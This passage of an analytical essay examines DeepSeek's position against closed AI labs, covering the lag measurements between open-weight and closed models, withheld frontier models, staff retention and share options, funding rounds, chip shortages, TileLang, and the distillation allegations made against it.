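They also find that the lag is shrinking by about half with each generation of models. In the latest generation, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But they measured how long open-weight models took to pass the first important closed model of each generation, and that time can shrink while later closed models pull further ahead. AISI likewise found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. But it warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5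 made in April 2026.

That warning matters because the time a gap takes to close can be measured only after it has closed. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, those models took full control in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, so open-weight models were improving, but it had not closed the gap with the American models, and nobody could yet say how long that would take.

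A customer with new and difficult work would probably notice a lag in general ability closer to six to ten months than to Epoch AI's four months. None of the measurements shows a lag of several years.

### Models that nobody can buy

All these figures count from release dates, so they miss any lead a company has before it releases a model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On CAISI's private programming test it scored 80%, while GLM-5.2, which came out two months later, scored 42%. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, it waited 114 days before the general release of Fable. OpenAI had earlier held GPT-4 for 218 days.

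If a closed company waits four months longer than its open-weight rivals before releasing a model, its real lead is four months longer than the public lag. By late 2026 the unseen part of the lead may have been large. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

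Keeping a model for a company's own researchers strengthens Amodei's feedback argument, because rivals cannot rent it. But holding it back could hurt closed companies commercially, since an unreleased model earns no subscription revenue and open-weight rivals get more time to match the models on sale.

### What a month is worth

The faster the frontier moves, the larger the gap in ability that a given lag represents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. METR reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag of L months is a factor of 2^(L/3.6) in task length, which is about 2.2 for four months and about 5.7 for nine.

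METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. An open-weight model four months behind would manage about 12.5 hours, and one nine months behind less than five. In March 2025, when the frontier stood at one hour, a model behind by the same factor of 2.2 as the four-month case would have managed 28 minutes. The difference has therefore grown from about half an hour to more than 14 hours. For a fixed lag, the ratio also grows if progress speeds up. At a slower pace, with a doubling time of seven months, a four-month lag would be a factor of only 1.5.

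So customers can have a growing reason to pay for a closed model even if the lag stays constant, provided they have longer tasks to give it. Someone with ten-hour tasks may be happy with the cheaper open-weight model.

### Liang's reply

In the leaked transcript, Liang tells the investors that Anthropic's lead is a passing phase and that cost, time, and user experience will separate large models in the end. He ranks cost first and experience last, though experience does keep some customers loyal.

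Liang concedes a good deal by including time, since he says that being a few months earlier or later makes a difference. That is nearly enough to make the commercial case for closed models. He also estimates a longer current lag than most measurements show. In one rather muddled answer he gives figures from six months to two years, settles on one to two years behind the United States, and says he wants to cut this to six months or even three. He also admits that DeepSeek is a long way behind a competitor's larger, unreleased model and cannot match it with a model of DeepSeek's current size.

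What he says about cost has better support, at least against older flagship models. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for V4 Pro, which performed about as well overall. But closed companies also sell cheaper models, and V4 Pro's advantage was much smaller when CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

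Liang shares Amodei's premise that AI will speed up AI research, so he expects progress to be non-linear and wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful first to its own researchers. He doesn't discuss the obvious difficulty, that a company with a better model should be able to speed up its research more. His best answer is probably that the next big step, models that go on learning after training, depends more on ideas than on chips, so a follower might find it first.

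### Companies that stopped releasing their best models

Some companies that once released their leading models now keep them closed. Meta had built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama series, but Epoch AI's May 2026 data listed its new model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the index when Meta launched it in April, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released twelve days later, scored 151.6. After publishing its weights while it was behind, Meta withheld them once it had a better model than the open-weight ones. OpenAI and Baidu had followed a similar pattern in 2025.

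This explanation fits Alibaba less well. The same data listed two of its Qwen models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as API-only, although Alibaba has published the weights of many others. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9, slightly less than an open-weight Qwen model released two months earlier. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, barely more than the 148.2 of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Alibaba had almost no lead to protect in either case, and may have wanted customers to buy from its own cloud service. Liang asked the investors what ByteDance gained by keeping its models closed. Keeping a model closed at least stops other hosts from selling it for less, even when rivals have models just as good.

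## Whether DeepSeek's team and research are a lasting advantage

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and read its papers, so a lasting advantage would have to come from something the company can't publish. In 2024 Liang said this was its team.

### How DeepSeek hires and works

Liang told Waves that there were no wizards behind V2. The team was mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university, and none had come back from abroad. In ChinaTalk's translation, he describes a company without fixed roles, ranks or separate departments. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval and recruit interested colleagues, and the company gave promising ideas more people and chips. MLA began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

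Liang had explained his preference for beginners in 2023. The tech outlet 字母AI's *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？* (2026) quotes him saying that experienced people tell you at once how a thing should be done, while inexperienced ones keep trying until they find what suits the present situation. A good example since then is Native Sparse Attention, which saves computation on long texts by having the model attend to only part of them. Its first author, Yuan Jingyang, was a Peking University doctoral student interning at DeepSeek, and the paper won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Liang was one of its 15 authors, at least 12 of whom had also worked on R1, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025).

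In the leaked 2026 transcript, Liang says that as a rule of thumb, company-wide projects such as releasing V4 should take up no more than half of anyone's time, and people can spend the rest on whatever they think is important. He discourages overtime because people under pressure don't explore.

A rival could adopt all of these practices as company policy. Liang would presumably answer, as he did about High-Flyer's sales team, that such practices work only in combination. But a company can offer free access to chips only if it has chips to spare.

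### Where the authors came from

The best outside evidence on the team is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found usable records for 211 and affiliations for 201, and reconstructed each person's career from the institutions listed on their publications.

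Of the 201, 111 (55%) had only had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for one year. The result is similar in the Hoover Institution's June 2026 update, which covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (54%) had purely Chinese careers.

These figures support Liang's claim that China can train its own researchers, but the individual records are unreliable. Zegart and Johnston list Liang himself among the people who moved back and forth between China and the United States. Liang studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a Chinese hedge fund, so OpenAlex has almost certainly confused him with someone who has the same name. They also say Wang Bingxuan settled in America, while the Chinese press reports that he moved from DeepSeek to Tencent. The current employers they list for some authors include a children's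 hospital in Boston and a drug company.

Such errors probably exaggerate foreign experience, because merging two people's records can only add countries to a career. The true share of purely Chinese careers may therefore be higher than 55%, although the method misses any stay abroad that produced no publication.

The same problem weakens another of the study's conclusions, that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all". The average author had 61 publications, which would be extraordinary for a team of recent graduates and is easier to explain if the catalogue lists other people's work under their names. Some authors were also not researchers, as V3's list included 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

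### Departures and share options

DeepSeek's team is a lasting advantage only if it stays together. At least five of its core researchers left between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, by 字母AI's count. Guo Daya, a core contributor to R1, went to ByteDance, Wang went to Tencent, and Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi, which reportedly offered her around ten million yuan a year. DeepSeek's V4 report marks ten of its nearly 300 research and engineering authors as having left.

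That is only about 3%, though it probably excludes people who left before work on V4 began. For comparison, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). ByteDance employs far more AI staff, so that count alone doesn't mean it is worse at keeping them.

The Hoover update reports that the "key team" of authors on every paper still numbered 31 after two more papers. But this count doesn't show how many of them still worked at DeepSeek, because the company credits people who have left. Guo was on all of the first five papers and had gone to ByteDance by the time V4 came out.

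超聚焦 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* that Guo left because he wanted to work on agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, and that DeepSeek gave them low priority while ByteDance offered ample resources. DeepSeek had formed its own agent team by the summer, and in October it put that team at the centre of a new product department. If the report is right, DeepSeek's bottom-up system failed in the kind of case it was meant to handle, where a strong researcher sees the next important thing before the company does.

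Liang told investors that keeping the team together was the company's greatest challenge. If nobody left, he said, DeepSeek would certainly reach AGI, and any other problem could delay it by only a year or so. In Gelonghui's copy of the transcript, he says that share options issued around the first funding round had largely removed the risk of people leaving. He thinks DeepSeek needs to secure only its most important and longest-serving employees, because the others came for the work.

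The options seem to be helping DeepSeek keep its staff. Feng Yuchen 冯雨晨 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody at DeepSeek is starting a company"), found that news of departures had become rare since that round. The sums are large enough to explain this. At a valuation of 500 billion yuan, each 1% of the company is worth 5 billion yuan, or 10 million yuan per person if split among 500 employees. Feng puts the staff at several hundred.

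This makes the moat look more ordinary than it did in 2024, when Liang said people were drawn by the hardest problems and the pleasure of seeing others follow their work. Options are a good way to keep a team, but any highly valued company can offer them, whether or not it publishes its weights. They also give people less reason to stay once they can sell their shares, and DeepSeek is preparing to go public.

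DeepSeek is also changing the team it wants to preserve. In June it said it would at least double every department. Tao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that in September the company advertised about 150 jobs, none in research, for engineers with two to ten years' experience. Running a large service probably requires experienced engineers. But Liang built the culture he described with recent graduates in a small company, and nobody yet knows whether that culture will survive the company doubling in size.

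### From self-funding to the stock market

In 2024 Liang told Waves that DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans. He said that money had never been the problem and that more investment did not mean more innovation, or the big companies would already have monopolised innovation.

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan at a valuation of nearly 400 billion in its first outside round, which ran from April to the end of June 2026. Kong Yuexin 孔月昕 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, reports that about 20 billion came from Liang and 10 billion from Tencent. The battery maker CATL put in about 5 billion, and a state AI fund also took part. A second round followed within months. Zhang Jingwei 张经纬 (2026), in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, puts it at 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion. In mid-November, Feng Yuchen reported that this round had not fully closed. DeepSeek hired a chief financial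 officer in September. According to media reports, it plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027.

All of this is consistent with the claim that closed-source moats are temporary, and even with what Liang said about financing, which he limited to the short term. But it ends the conditions under which he made the argument. In 2024 he could call open source a cultural act partly because High-Flyer funded DeepSeek and no outside shareholder could object. If the reported valuations are right, outside investors will own roughly a quarter of the company after the second round. That shouldn't be enough to make Liang close the models, but he will have to explain to shareholders why he gives them away.

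The rounds are hard to reconcile with his remark about investment and innovation. DeepSeek apparently doesn't need the money to survive. Liang told the investors that $1 billion of annual revenue would roughly cover all its costs, including research. Kong reports that annualised revenue has since reached that level, after doubling in about three months. Liang wants the money mainly for chips, because he now thinks better research depends on having more of them.

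### Chips

Liang's other 2024 remark about money has held up better. He said "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and two years later, with 51 billion yuan on the way, he was still worried about finding chips to buy. In the transcript he says he would gladly spend all the money on Nvidia hardware within six months, but that DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done superbly if it managed to spend even 20 billion yuan in 2026.

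In the same transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, Liang says the company has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. In late 2024, ChinaTalk quoted an estimate by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had access to upwards of 50,000 such chips. Unless DeepSeek had since lost access to most of those, one of the two men is badly wrong. Liang should know the number better than Patel does, but he was explaining to investors why he needed their money, so he may have had a reason to understate it.

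He says that the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in most large models today are a small part of the total. They matter because the computation needed for training is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 800 billion active parameters therefore takes 16 times as much computation as training one with 50 billion on the same text. American companies rarely publish their models' active parameter counts, so the 800 billion figure is presumably Liang's estimate.

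Huawei can't fill the gap yet. Liang says that four of its 950-series chips are equivalent to one Nvidia GB300 and that Huawei is two years behind. Training a model as large as the largest American ones would take about 200,000 of these chips, and Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000, or 8%. Some of the new shareholders may help in the long run. Zhang lists the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT among the second-round investors.

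The chip shortage also affects the argument about the team. Liang says that Chinese researchers are behind American ones overall because they have had the computing power to run fewer experiments. If so, the colleagues he described as the moat in 2024, who grow by doing the work, grow more slowly at DeepSeek than they would at a company with ten times the chips. He also tells the investors that DeepSeek's people are no better than other companies' and that its strength is in how it organises them. By his account, then, a stable team ensures that DeepSeek will eventually reach its goal, but its chip supply determines when. If a competitor is sure to get there first, DeepSeek's team may be good, but it isn't much of a moat.

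### TileLang and Nvidia's software

Liang is more hopeful about software. Programs for AI chips consist largely of kernels, short routines that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as fast as the hardware allows. Most engineers write them in Nvidia's CUDA, so moving to another company's chips means rewriting years of work. TileLang is a higher-level language in which a programmer describes how to divide the data into blocks and leaves much of the detail to a compiler. Much of the same code could also run on Huawei's chips, given a good compiler for them.

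According to the transcript, Liang thinks TileLang, together with AI that can write the kernels, could reproduce the whole CUDA ecosystem. He expects everyone to accept within a year that Chinese chips have no software problem, only a shortage of production. He calls TileLang a DeepSeek technology, although it is an open-source project that began at Peking University. In the transcript, he also says DeepSeek used it to train V3, which may be another recognition error.

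Some signs suggest that he is right about the direction. On 30 September DeepSeek released software for running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Zhang cites press reports that DeepSeek will pretrain its next model, V5, on those chips in 2027. The reports say that until now Ascend chips had only run DeepSeek's finished models. Training a model on them would be a much better test of his view than anything in the transcript.

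Liang gives American export controls much of the credit for pushing Chinese companies to switch from Nvidia's chips. He says they would have little reason to take the trouble if they could buy those chips freely. So although the controls hold DeepSeek back now, they may eventually weaken Nvidia.

His argument also casts doubt on an advantage he claims for DeepSeek. He told the same investors that rivals could not serve DeepSeek's models as cheaply because optimising them is so hard. But if AI can write kernels well enough to rebuild what Nvidia took nearly two decades to build, it can presumably help Alibaba or a small hosting company optimise a single model.

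### Distillation and originality

Whether DeepSeek innovates or follows depends partly on where its training data came from. OpenAI has accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory* lists the alleged total for the three as more than 16 million conversations through over 24,000 fake accounts.

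That total covers all three companies, so it doesn't measure what DeepSeek alone did. But even 1% of it would be 160,000 conversations, a fifth as many as the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A company that chose its questions well could learn a lot from that many answers.

DeepSeek's fullest public answer is the denial in its R1 paper. *Nature* published a version of the paper in September 2025 after peer review, which is rare for a large language model. DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used in response to the reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Reviewers can ask for a clearer description, but they can't normally search a company's training data for outputs from another company's model. DeepSeek's 2025 statements about R1 also can't answer an accusation about Claude made in 2026.

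Nobody knows how much distillation shortens the lag. To find out, a company would have to train two copies of a model, one with the closed models' outputs and one without, and measure the gap between them in months. Neither DeepSeek nor its accusers seem to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without copying o1, but its base model had already been trained on web pages containing some answers from OpenAI's models.

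Distillation supports Liang's claim that closed-source moats are temporary, but weakens his claim that DeepSeek's team and research are a lasting advantage. If a rival can learn from a closed model by asking it questions, secret weights protect a company even less than Liang said in 2024. But a follower that needs those answers depends on the leader and is still imitating in Liang's sense. It would also be vulnerable if the leaders stopped selling their best models, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos Preview.

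This objection doesn't apply to DeepSeek's architectural work. A model's answers don't reveal how its attention works, so DeepSeek could not have distilled MLA or Native Sparse Attention from anyone. These inventions make models cheaper to run. DeepSeek has a weaker record of giving models new abilities. R1 followed o1, and 字母AI says the agent team aims to build a rival to Claude Code, which Anthropic had released a year earlier. If DeepSeek were the first to build a model that keeps learning after training, that would be the clearest case yet of the originality Liang called for.

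### How China received the argument

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium at which Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on government policy. Reuters, in a report carried by Fidelity, noted how young he looked among the grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. The next month he appeared briefly in state television's coverage of a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping, though the official account did not quote him. The government clearly wanted to be seen with him, but these invitations are weak evidence that it had adopted his views on open source.

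Much of the press treated R1 as a national victory. ChinaTalk's *deepseek the view from china* collected some of the reactions. *Daily Economic News* ran a headline in which AI experts said China had caught up with the US. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek an achievement that shaped the nation's destiny, and Zhou Hongyi of the security company Qihoo 360 included it in a Chinese team of "Avengers" that would counter American dominance. They were celebrating that China had closed a gap that Liang had said was not the real one.

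Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai magazine, endorsed Liang's call for originality and then applied it to DeepSeek, pointing out that a model about as good as OpenAI's latest was still far from surpassing OpenAI. It said the real triumph would come when DeepSeek released a next-generation model on the level of GPT-5 before OpenAI did. By CAISI's measurements, DeepSeek reached about that level with V4 Pro, eight months after GPT-5 came out.

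Investors also praised DeepSeek, in their case for reproducing other people's work quickly and openly. Li Guangmi, who runs the investment firm Shixiang, held a discussion in Beijing on 26 January 2025, and the notes appeared in English as Momentum Asia's *why big techs didnt use the deepseek approach*. The participants attributed DeepSeek's good reputation to its being first to release implementations of ideas such as o1. Shixiang later became a DeepSeek shareholder.

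The most important response came from other AI companies. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of the progress in Chinese open models during 2025 to R1, after which many more companies began releasing open models. Chinese firms had once copied Llama's attention designs, but some, including Moonshot and Z.ai, now followed DeepSeek instead and built on its designs.
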